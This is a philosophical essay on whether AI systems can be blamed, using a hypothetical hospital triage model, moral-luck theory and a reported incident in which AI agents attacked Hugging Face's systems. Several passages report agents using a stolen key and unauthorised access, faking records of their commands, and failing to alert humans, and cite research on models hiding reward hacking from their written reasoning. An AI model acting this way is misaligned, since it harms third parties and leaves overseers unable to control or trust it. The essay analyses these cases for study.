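John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version of the second test in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They ask whether the process that led to the act would have responded to different reasons, rather than whether the person could have acted differently in exactly the same situation. A shoplifter who would put the goods back on seeing a guard responds to reasons, but someone with a compulsion so strong that they would steal in front of the guard does not.

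On their account, the process must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can make sense of. It must also be able to act on them, but this requires only that there be some possible situation in which it would act on a good reason to do otherwise.

The triage model responds to some facts that are reasons to treat a patient sooner, since it presumably ranks a patient higher when the notes mention crushing chest pain. But it doesn't recognise moral reasons. A nurse who knew that a patient spoke little of the local language could treat a short note as a reason to ask more questions, whereas the model learned to treat every short note as a sign that little was wrong.

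The Hugging Face agents were at least better at recognising reasons. Greenblatt describes one that considered using a stolen key to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the "huge ethical risks", though it continued with the rest of the attack. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset through an account it had no right to use. It asked the other agents for their consent and dropped the idea after one objected that this would be manipulating a real person. A few agents refused to take any part in the attack.

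Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it, but they didn't look for a way.

Fischer and Ravizza's low bar for acting on reasons is easier to check with agents than with people, because a person's choice can't be rerun. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal model, so agents that joined and agents that refused almost certainly had identical weights. The process could therefore produce a refusal. However, runs differ partly by chance, and a refusal produced by chance would not be a response to a reason. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT's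 standing instructions and set-up could make such attacks far rarer. This shows a strong response to the surroundings people provide, but an agent can follow instructions without understanding why an attack is wrong.

### Knowing, and going on anyway

The triage model could not have inferred that a short note might mean a language barrier. Nothing in its training distinguished those notes from other short ones, and it had no way to get more information.

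The agents had the relevant information. According to OpenAI, one of them described using a leaked password token against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, and then added, "Yet goal solution". Another wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. One agent summed up its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." Greenblatt reports that the investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often recognised that the behaviour was unintended. They found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

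If a human hacker had left such notes, a prosecutor would use them as evidence. Under the Model Penal Code, the hacker would have entered the systems purposely, and the notes would show at least a conscious disregard of the risk that nobody had permitted the access. If the agents' notes express intent in the same way, then the agents intended the harm even though the people at OpenAI did not, just as an employee can commit a crime that the employer did not intend.

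An agent that mistook a real system for a simulated one would have a better excuse than one that knew the system was real. Anthropic concluded that its own models had been biased towards this mistake. A person who honestly thought they were in a simulation would not know they were breaking into anything, though they could still be at fault for ignoring signs that it was real.

Criminal law does not recognise intent in a model. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) explains that the law treats AI as software or property, without legal personhood, the capacity to act or a guilty mind. He gives the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of a royal palace with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had told a chatbot companion about his plan, which it called "very wise", and it had assured him that he could do it. The judge found that this encouragement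 was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks a person who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts have held that even "oh goody" can be enough encouragement.

### Owning and explaining the act

Everything so far relies on what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint made a model change its answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test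 settings they mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

Those models are old, but newer results are similar. In the reward hacking experiments by Hu and colleagues in 2026, the written reasoning of two models concealed nearly all of their cheating. The triage model would probably do no better if a family asked it for an explanation. As a language model, it could truthfully write that the notes described no alarming symptoms, without mentioning the length of the notes.

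People also give false reasons without lying. In a 1970s experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, then said they chose it for its quality. We still hold shoppers responsible for what they buy. To be blamed, a model would need some access to its own workings, but not perfect access.

There is some evidence of such access. In experiments reported in 2025, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models at this, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the matching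 concept in its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it.

So the model checked the word against something like a record of what it had been about to write, rather than simply reading its answer and guessing. But the check was unreliable, and an experimenter could make the model claim a word that was never its own. This falls well short of the ownership needed for blame. Fischer and Ravizza require people to see themselves as the source of their actions and to accept that others may fairly resent those actions.

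The reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts may be more trustworthy than most, because the agents seem to have written it without expecting anyone to check it. They worked hard to fake the record of their actions, and Greenblatt reports clear evidence of faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. But they showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" An agent that wanted to look innocent would probably not have written that it was attacking a company without permission. Even an honest note does not prove that recognizing the wrongdoing affected what the agent did next, since most agents that wrote such notes carried on as before.

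### What a punishment would reach

Anyone who still wants to punish the agent that went ahead first has to decide what "the agent" is. That question rarely comes up with a human offender, because a person has one body and one memory. With a model, there are at least three candidates.

| What to punish | What could be done to it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Delete them, lock them away or retrain them | The same weights also produced the agents that refused |
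| One running copy | Shut it down | It stops anyway when its task ends, and a reset can wipe out its memory of the act |
| A persona, meaning a character the model has learned to play | Train the model not to play it | Other models can learn to play the same character |

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model. That was a sensible precaution, but as a punishment it would have been unfair to any copy that had refused to take part. Praise raises the same difficulty. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the name of an agent that had declined, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered", but that copy had presumably stopped running weeks earlier.

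Retraining can change how a model behaves, and reinforcement learning gives low scores for bad behaviour, but a low score is a punishment only if it is bad for the model. Sparrow argued that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* similarly argues that praise and blame are rational only towards beings that can feel things such as pride and shame. Nobody has shown that current models can feel anything, and their descriptions of feelings are weak evidence because they learned to write from people who have feelings.

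Whether this test matters depends on what blame is for. People who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer can blame the model only if it can suffer. If the aim is only to prevent the next break-in, the developer can retrain the model without settling whether it has feelings, but then it is hard to see what calling the model blameworthy adds to calling it faulty.

### Why sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models built like today's language models cannot be morally responsible at all, however impressive their output. The argument has four premises:

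1. Only an agent that can commit itself to a course of action can be morally responsible. A person who deliberately deceives someone has made such a commitment, and a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure has not.
2. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard an action as one's own.
3. An agent with these abilities has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
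4. Language models have neither ability.

A thermometer illustrates the second premise. Its display of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it is not mistaken about anything. When someone thinks they see a dog in the yard, their thought is about a dog whether or not anyone else interprets it that way, and if there is no dog, they are mistaken. Philosophers say that the thought has *intrinsic intentionality* and the thermometer's display has *derived intentionality*.

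The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text and then usually draws one at random. If "continue" has a probability of 0.7 and "stop" has 0.3, the model will continue in about seven runs out of ten. Keshet argues that this randomness makes an action unpredictable but doesn't make it anyone's own, because nobody in the process weighs the options or endorses the result.

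That is right, but it shows only that randomness does not add responsibility, not that randomness removes it. If a developer switched off the random draw and always took the most likely word, the question of whether the model had reasons would be the same. The answer depends on how the model arrives at the probabilities.

On that point, Keshet relies on how models learn. Training rewards predicting the next word, not grasping what words mean, and a model that has only seen text has nothing to connect its words to the world. Keshet adds that models which also process images often neglect them in favour of text. But this account fits pre-training better than the later stages. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, but in reinforcement learning a model generates its own attempts by sampling and learns from the results. The Hugging Face agents had learned partly by acting on computer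 systems that responded to them. Their training therefore involved more than predicting other people's sentences, though it may not have produced understanding.

*Functionalists* hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so anything organised in the right way has a mind, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Keshet replies that producing the same output from the same input does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. A functionalist could agree, because functionalism concerns a system's internal organisation, which can differ greatly between systems with the same outputs. The reply therefore leaves open whether some model is organised in the right way. Research on the insides of models could help answer this, but only for someone who already accepts functionalism.

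*Compatibilists* such as Fischer and Ravizza hold that an act can be free even if earlier events fully determined it, as long as it came about in the right way. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical patterns, not reasons, govern what a model does. However, both descriptions can be true. A full account of a person's brain would mention only cells and chemicals, yet the person might still have acted for a reason. The test is how behaviour changes when the reasons change, and the agents' record on that test is mixed.

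Keshet is more convincing about ownership. A model may say in one conversation that people should keep promises and argue in another for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People are inconsistent too, but others can hold them to what they said last week, whereas each new run of a model normally starts with no record of the last one.

Keshet concludes that responsibility "remains with" designers, deployers, users and institutions. But even if a model cannot be blamed, it does not follow that someone else can, and in the triage case there may be nobody to blame.

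### Training as upbringing

A defender of the model could also say that it did not choose its training. OpenAI rewarded a model for finding ways around obstacles, so it seems unfair to blame the model for doing the same thing later. People don't choose their upbringing either, though. A thief who grew up among thieves may deserve some sympathy, but most people would still hold the thief responsible. If an unchosen past excused everyone, nobody would ever deserve blame. Some philosophers accept that conclusion because luck helps form a person's character.

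The comparison with upbringing has limits. Adults have usually had years to look critically at their upbringing, and other people have told them when they behaved badly. A model's weights stay fixed after training unless somebody changes them. An agent can reconsider its plans during a run, but it usually loses whatever it learned when the run ends. Developers also have far more control than parents do, because they can select every example, compare thousands of copies and start again if they dislike the result.

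A better human comparison may be a person whose character someone else has engineered. Fischer and Ravizza think that people are not responsible for acts that result from interference such as secret tampering with their brains, because the process behind the act is not their own. Training differs from tampering because the model had no character of its own beforehand to override. But the model also never had the chance to make the results of its training its own.

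A model's unchosen past does not by itself excuse it, because people do not choose their upbringing either and can still be blamed. But this comparison does not show that the model is blameworthy. People can be blamed despite their upbringing because they pass the other tests for blame, and a model that passed those tests could be blamed too.

### Moral agents without minds

Some philosophers think the tests are too strict. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without a mind. Such an agent has to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without being prompted, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. It must also be capable of doing good or harm. People judge the agent by setting a limit on something they can observe and checking whether the agent stays within that limit.

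This is easy to apply to the triage model, although a model that stopped learning before release may not meet the condition about changing its own rules. The hospitals could set the limit for every language group at the old method's average of one missed emergency per 4,000 patients. On the figures assumed earlier, the model misses an emergency in about one in 1,900 patients who speak little of the local language, so it exceeds the limit.

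People can judge a model's conduct without a theory of its mind, but that judgement isn't blame. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* argues that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi and Sanders hold that people can monitor, modify or delete such an agent. Hospitals already treat faulty equipment in a similar way, without blaming it.

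*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) stays closer to the usual idea of responsibility but reduces it to conditions that a computer could calculate. Under this definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by doing something else. Beckers assumes that a program has control whenever it runs correctly.

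Beckers starts with the same broad test for causation as Porter and colleagues, but on its own it counts too many things as causes. Suppose two assassins aim at the same person, and the second bullet can hit only if the first one doesn't. The first assassin never fires, and the second kills the victim. Under the broad test, the first assassin's failure to fire is a cause of the death, because it let the second bullet through. Beckers avoids this by also requiring that some other action would not have led to the same result by the same route or part of it. If the first assassin had fired, the victim would have died by part of the same route, so the failure to fire is not a cause.

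The condition about belief compares what the agent did (*a*) with some alternative (*b*), using the agent's own estimates of probability. The agent meets the condition if

P(outcome | *a*) > P(outcome | *b*)

or if the two probabilities are equal but *a* was more likely to be the cause. The second option is for cases like a firing squad, where each of ten soldiers knows that the prisoner will die anyway. It would also cover an agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face because its peers were already doing it. Staying out might not have prevented the attack, but it would have made the agent less likely to be one of its causes.

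For one of the six patients who died in the triage case, the action is ranking the patient low and the alternative is ranking the patient high. The low ranking caused the death, since prompt treatment would have prevented it. Suppose the model's internal scores amount to a belief that the patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying if ranked low and a 1 in 50,000 chance if ranked high. The first chance is higher, so the model meets the condition and is responsible for the death.

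It is responsible only to a tiny degree, however. Beckers measures the degree by how much the action raised the probability of the outcome, plus a weight *α* times how much it raised the probability of causing it. If a low ranking causes a death exactly when a high ranking would have prevented it, both differences are 0.0001 − 0.00002 = 0.00008, and the degree is

0.00008 × (1 + *α*)

A nurse who recognised the emergency, estimated the two chances at 30% and 5%, and still made the patient wait would score 0.25 × (1 + *α*), about 3,000 times the model's score. That matches the common view that the nurse would deserve blame and the model would deserve hardly any.

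But the definition also makes the model responsible, to some degree, for nearly every death that a higher ranking would have prevented. It makes the developer responsible too, because the developer could have lowered the risk by running all 200 checks, even though they cost far more than they were worth. Beckers accepts these results because responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame. Deciding whether to blame the model or the developer still requires considering the downsides of the alternative, such as moving one patient down the triage list to move another up.

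The calculation also depends on treating a score as a belief about someone's chance of dying. If the model learned only to copy staff's urgency ratings, it may contain no such estimate, in which case it would not meet the condition about belief and would not be responsible at all.

### The comparison with companies

People already blame oil companies for spills and banks for fraud, though companies have no bodies and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that AI systems resemble such organisations. Both can pursue goals without being human, and under certain conditions both might qualify as responsible moral agents.

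In 2011, List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for a group to be responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. List (2019) adds in *Group Responsibility* that a group's responsibility is not just the sum of its members'. If a hospital committee's rules produce a decision that every member opposes, the committee itself could bear the responsibility that blaming its members leaves unassigned.

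The triage model does not meet the second condition, because it cannot judge whether its way of ranking people is fair. The Hugging Face agents come closer to meeting it, since some of them judged the attack to be wrong.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents are too different for this comparison to be a good guide. One important difference is that a company contains people. When someone blames a company, its directors can feel ashamed, apologise, change its rules and pay from its funds. A model has nobody inside it to do these things. The comparison therefore answers the objection that only a single conscious being can be responsible, but not the objection that a responsible entity must include at least one conscious being.

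List does not claim that current AI systems are ready to bear responsibility. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or someone had agreed in advance to take over liability for it. The article objects that the first condition is too strict, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to take over liability can fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. In the triage case, that would mean looking again at the developer or the hospitals.

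### Legal personhood

A *legal person* is anything that can have rights and duties under the law, whether or not it can deserve blame. A newborn baby is a legal person but cannot deserve blame. A legislature could likewise make an AI system a legal person without making it any more capable of guilt.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose deciding whether to hold an AI system responsible by asking what would be useful. They treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI system could be sued without having the right to vote. Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law has dealt with a similar problem by letting courts seize a ship when its owner is out of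 reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

This works only if the court can tell which agent it is dealing with, so Leibo and colleagues want each agent to have a fixed identity, perhaps a cryptographic one. The Hugging Face agents set up a similar system themselves. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 published cryptographic keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by 13 July, according to Greenblatt. But signatures are reliable only if agents check them, and one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

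Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, reject the reading of maritime law behind this proposal. When a court hears a case against a ship, or against 422 casks of wine, as the US Supreme Court did in 1828, it decides what happens to the property, whoever owns it, and does not treat the property as a person. They found that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. They don't want this to be permanent, because they expect the law to become incoherent if it keeps treating some very advanced future systems as objects. But they distinguish between persons that the law creates, such as companies, and persons that it recognises because of what they are, such as human beings. A legislature could make an AI system a person of the first kind without deciding whether it was one of the second.

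Another worry is that personhood would obscure human responsibility and let people off too lightly. Krook finds the idea of holding AI agents criminally responsible unsatisfying in practice. He would instead hold people directly responsible if they use agents or carry out jobs for them, and create separate offences for developers. The worry is strongest when a company is behind the system, because the company could give its AI "person" very little money and leave victims to sue the AI. It is weaker when an agent has outlived its owner, since there is no human responsibility left to obscure.

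In the triage case, the developer and the hospitals are easy to find, and the model has no money. Making it a legal person would give the families one more defendant, but any compensation would still have to come from somebody else.

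## How much the bad outcome should count

Suppose a second company, Birch, builds its own triage model, using the same kind of training records and the same standard tests as the triage developer. A model's weights start out as random numbers, and Birch's happen to lead its model away from the shortcut, so nobody dies because of a short note. The triage developer took just as much care, but six patients died. Whether the triage developer deserves more blame than Birch depends on how much the outcome should count.

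### The control principle

Many philosophers think we should judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors they control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the *control principle* and adds the corollary that two people should not be judged differently if they differ only in things beyond their control. Suppose two drivers take every precaution, but one hits and kills a dog that runs in front of the car. Few people would blame that driver more than the other. By the same reasoning, the triage developer is no more to blame than Birch.

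People judge differently once some carelessness is involved. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk in the snow and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. It seems wrong to only fine Peter for killing a child, but also wrong to imprison Hal for hitting a tree.

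Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised the puzzle of *moral luck* in a pair of essays in 1976. Moral luck occurs when it is correct to judge someone morally for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control. Williams expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel argues that we shouldn't give up the control principle just because everyday judgments seem to contradict it. When people notice a new way in which someone lacked control, they become less willing to blame that person, so the principle is more than a rough generalisation from a few clear cases.

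### The lorry driver

In a revised version of his essay, reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, Williams gives his best-known example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab, can only wish that the accident had not happened, but the driver wishes that he had acted differently. Williams calls the driver's feeling *agent-regret*. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he got over it too easily.

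Agent-regret often includes a wish to make amends, and Williams suggests a way to tell this wish from a mere willingness to pay. If the driver would stop feeling uneasy once an insurer had compensated the victim, with somebody else paying the premiums, he was only concerned with who should bear the cost.

In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) describes agent-regret as distress over the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible, so a person can feel it without deserving blame. Nagel says that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself, so this is "not yet" a case of moral bad luck. It becomes one if he had neglected to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the death. He would then blame himself for the death, but if no child had run into the road, he would have blamed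 himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes.

The engineers who trained the triage model could reasonably feel agent-regret about the six deaths, and their colleagues might find it odd if they felt nothing, whereas Birch's engineers have nothing to regret. Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for consequences like these deaths, but a person can have this virtue without having been at fault.

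### Four kinds of luck

Nagel distinguishes four ways in which luck affects what people are judged for. The examples from model development are invented.

| Luck in | What the person does not control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results | How an action turns out | Two developers carelessly skip the same check, but only one of their models has learned a deadly shortcut |
| Circumstances | The situations and temptations a person faces | Two managers would both hide a bad test result to meet a deadline, but only one of them ever gets a bad result |
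| Character | A person's inclinations, abilities and temperament | One engineer is suspicious by nature and keeps probing a model that has passed its tests, while a more trusting engineer stops |
| Causes | The earlier events that determine what a person does | An engineer skips a check out of a habit picked up in a first job, and that habit had causes of its own |

Nagel's example of luck in circumstances is a man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and led a quiet life there. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp.

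The control principle is hard to apply consistently to all four kinds of moral luck. If people deserve no blame for results they did not control, it is not obvious why they deserve blame for a character they did not choose, or for acts that follow from it. Nagel fears that the part of a person left to judge shrinks to "an extensionless point". Many philosophers therefore accept some kinds and reject others, though any particular line has proved hard to justify. The triage developer and Birch differ only in their results.

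### Outcomes as evidence

One way to defend the control principle is to argue that a bad outcome gives others more reason to think a person is blameworthy, but does not make the person more blameworthy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Norvin Richards argued in 1986 that we rarely know exactly what someone intended or would have done, so we use what actually happened as evidence, even though it depends partly on luck.

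A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that half of all developers are careless, and that a careless developer's model has a 5% chance of killing someone, compared with 1% for a careful developer's model. If a model kills someone, the probability that its developer was careless rises from 50% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83%

If the model kills nobody, the probability that the developer was careless falls only to about 49%. A death is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that a developer was careful.

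But this evidence loses its value once investigators know how careful the developer was. If the records show that the triage developer and Birch took the same care, the six deaths are no longer a reason to think worse of the triage developer.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, warns against treating the outcome as conclusive evidence of how wholehearted an attempt was. A wholehearted attempt at murder is more likely to succeed than a halfhearted one, so success is some sign of wholeheartedness, but a court usually has better evidence. Even if older criminals tended to be more wholehearted than younger ones, it would be unjust to punish people according to their age.

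### More to be responsible for, but no more blame

Richards's argument does not explain why Hal and Peter still seem different when we know they were equally drunk. Michael Zimmerman explains the difference by distinguishing the *scope* of responsibility, meaning what someone is responsible for, from its *degree*, meaning how blameworthy they are. Peter is responsible for a death and Hal is not, but they are equally blameworthy. Similarly, if the triage developer and Birch had both carelessly skipped a check, the triage developer would be responsible for six deaths as well as a careless release, but no more blameworthy than Birch.

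Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to circumstances. A manager who would have hidden a bad test result, but never got one, is not responsible for hiding anything. In Zimmerman's view, this manager is still as blameworthy as one who did hide a result.

Hanna objects to this with the case of Jenny, who grew up in an isolated utopia and never learned to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated with a regime like the Nazis, but it seems harsh to blame her as much as someone who did. This is a good reason to doubt that luck in circumstances never matters. But it doesn't count against Zimmerman's view of Hal and Peter, because both actually drove drunk.

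Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, also reject moral luck. They find the control principle so plausible that only very strong reasons could justify giving it up, and they don't think its critics have provided any. *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* extends the argument to the law and concludes that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. On this view, Hal and Peter should get the same sentence, and when two developers are careless, it is harder to justify making only the unlucky one pay.

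### Outcomes that make blame worse

Many opponents of moral luck accept that a careless driver who kills a child should feel worse than one who hits nobody. Defenders of moral luck, such as Michael Moore, reply that if the driver should blame himself more, there is no good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. But a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should also feel much worse than a driver who hit nobody, and he deserves no blame at all. So the fact that someone should feel worse because of a death is not enough to show that he is more blameworthy because of it.

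If Moore is right, the next question is how much difference the outcome makes. Nagel observes that in cases of negligence, judgments of blame seem to follow a product:

blame = fault × seriousness of the outcome

Taken literally, this would clear Hal completely, so creating a risk has to count for something even if nobody gets hurt. Suppose it counts as 1 and each death adds another 1. Multiplying the total by the developer's fault gives a blame score, so a bad outcome can increase blame only if the developer was already at fault. A careless developer with a fault of 0.2 would score 0.2 if nobody died and 1.4 if six people died. The triage developer's fault is 0, so its score is 0 however many people die.

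Nagel thinks the product does not fit every case. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian officers, persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar. They would have been heroes if they had succeeded, but they failed, and they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their troops received. Nagel denies that a person can always make some decision, reasonable at the time, that protects them from reproach however things turn out.

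Williams makes a similar point about a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Only success can justify the choice in the painter's own eyes. If an injury on the way to Tahiti ended his career, he would never know whether he had been right to go, but if he turned out to be a bad painter, he would know he had been wrong. The shortcut resembles the second kind of failure because it made the model worse at its intended task.

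This is a more serious problem for the triage developer, because releasing a model that is bound to miss some emergencies is also a gamble. But anyone who judges a gamble by its results has to count all of them. If 15% of all missed emergencies were fatal, the same share as among the 40 that the shortcut caused, about 75 patients a year would have died under the old method and 45 under the model, so the gamble turned out well overall.

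Williams argues that people injured by a justified choice can have a fair complaint, even if everyone else is right to accept the justification. The families' complaint could be a reason to give them an explanation or some form of redress without being a reason to blame the developer.

### Punishment as a lottery

Even if Hal and Peter are equally blameworthy, there might be another reason to punish them differently. Lewis looks for one in the case of Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. Dee kills his enemy and Dum misses. They are equally wicked and dangerous. Punishing Dee more does not deter successful murders in particular, because nobody who attempts murder separately chooses whether to succeed.

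Lewis imagines a system in which everyone convicted of attempted murder draws a straw, whether or not the victim died. Those who draw a short straw die, and the rest go free. The more dangerous the attempt was, the more short straws there are, so the criminal faces a risk of death similar to the victim's. Armies once punished mutinous regiments in a similar way, by executing one soldier in ten.

Lewis suggests that existing law is a disguised version of this lottery. Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), explain the comparison: the criminal enters the lottery by firing the gun, luck determines whether the bullet hits, and the punishment depends on both.

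The same idea could apply to careless developers. Suppose a developer releases a model with a 5% chance of killing someone, and the law punishes developers only if their models do kill. That developer faces a 5% chance of punishment. A developer who created a 20% risk would face a 20% chance, and courts would not have to estimate either risk.

Lewis is not convinced that such a lottery is just. It treats equally guilty people alike by giving them the same odds, but some of them die and others go free. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery* reports a student's objection that people who deserve the same punishment should receive it, not just run the same risk of it. Lewis concludes that the lottery is the best available defence of punishing successful crimes more severely than failed attempts, but probably not a good enough one.

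The defence fails if nobody was at fault. Lewis describes the crime as "knowingly and wrongfully" exposing a victim to a serious risk, and this is what makes it fair to expose the criminal to a risk in return. The triage developer did not create a risk wrongfully, so it would be unfair to enter them in even a fair draw. It is also doubtful whether the argument covers ordinary negligence, because careless people often do not know that they are creating a risk.

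### What experiments show

Psychologists have measured how much outcomes affect people's judgments. Cushman used eight stories, each with eight versions. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes she will, and whether she does. Each participant read one version of every story. Separate groups of 160 people rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the act was, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment the person deserved.

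| Rating | Variation due to belief | Due to desire | Due to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected how wrong an act seemed, but it considerably affected blame and punishment. Participants even gave a little blame to people who caused harm they neither wanted nor expected.

No participant in this experiment saw the same story with two different endings. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery showed some people both endings. In their first story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath while she answers the phone. She comes back after five minutes and finds him drowned. Beth does the same thing and finds her son standing where she left him. One group of 196 people read about either Anna or Beth, and another group of 95 read about both.

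The table gives the effect of the drowning as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average ratings divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Rating | Effect among people who read one story | Effect among people who read both | Share of those who read both and rated the mothers equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

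When people could compare the two mothers, the effect shrank, and most people blamed them equally. Many still wanted to punish Anna more.

The second story is closer to AI development. A toymaker buys paint from a company that has had problems with lead, believes the problems are over and does not test the paint. In one of the two versions, three children die of lead poisoning. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% found the two toymakers equally blameworthy and 55% thought they deserved the same punishment. The outcome affected average blame almost as much as it did among people who read only one version (0.30 compared with 0.33), so the minority who saw a difference probably saw a large one.

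Kneer and Machery ran a further experiment with 566 people to look for the cause of the effect. Those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, while those who read the happy ending put it at 47%. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have realised the danger, but did not agree more strongly that she had realised it. This looks like hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) describes a related "backwards inference", in which people use an outcome to judge what was in someone's mind.

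Raising an estimate of a risk after an accident can be reasonable. But negligence depends on how likely the harm was given the information available beforehand, and the two mothers had the same information.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle about blame largely disappears, because most people do not believe in moral luck when they think about it. That conclusion may be premature, because they used only two stories, their participants were in the United States, and those who compared two agents always read the bad ending first. They also asked whether someone was "blameworthy", while Cushman asked how much "blame" the person deserved, and Cushman's wording may make people pay more attention to outcomes. Anna and the toymaker both seem at least a little careless, so neither story shows how people would compare the triage developer with Birch.

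### Judging a developer in hindsight

People who judge a real developer are usually like readers who have read only Anna's story. They know about the deaths but have not heard about a similar company whose model did no harm.

Hindsight bias matters most for precautions that take little effort. On the earlier figures, skipping all 200 checks was careless only if the chance of the loss was at least one in three. The real chance was 5%, so a juror would have to overestimate it greatly to find the developer careless. Skipping the single check for note length was careless if the chance was above 1 in 600, and the real chance was 1 in 4,000. After six deaths, a juror could easily put the chance above 1 in 600 and wrongly conclude that the developer had been careless.

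To limit the bias, a juror can imagine Birch and ask whether skipping the check for note length would look careless if nobody had died. Relying on evidence from before the deaths, such as test plans, internal messages and published research, also helps. These methods will not remove the bias completely, since some participants still judged Anna more harshly after reading about Beth.

The same comparison helps in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI complained of being singled out. If other labs ran equally dangerous tests with equally poor monitoring and nothing happened, they were lucky. Under the control principle, they deserve as much blame as OpenAI, and their luck does not reduce OpenAI's share. A lab that had no warnings would have been less careless, but OpenAI did have warnings, so the case against it does not depend only on hindsight.

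### Verdicts on the triage developer

None of the main answers gives a good reason to blame the triage developer for the six deaths, but they would differ from one another if the developer had carelessly skipped a check.

| View of outcomes | If the developer had been careless | As the case stands |
|---|---|---|
| They are only evidence of fault | No more blame than an equally careless developer whose model harmed nobody | No blame, because the other evidence shows that it took reasonable care |
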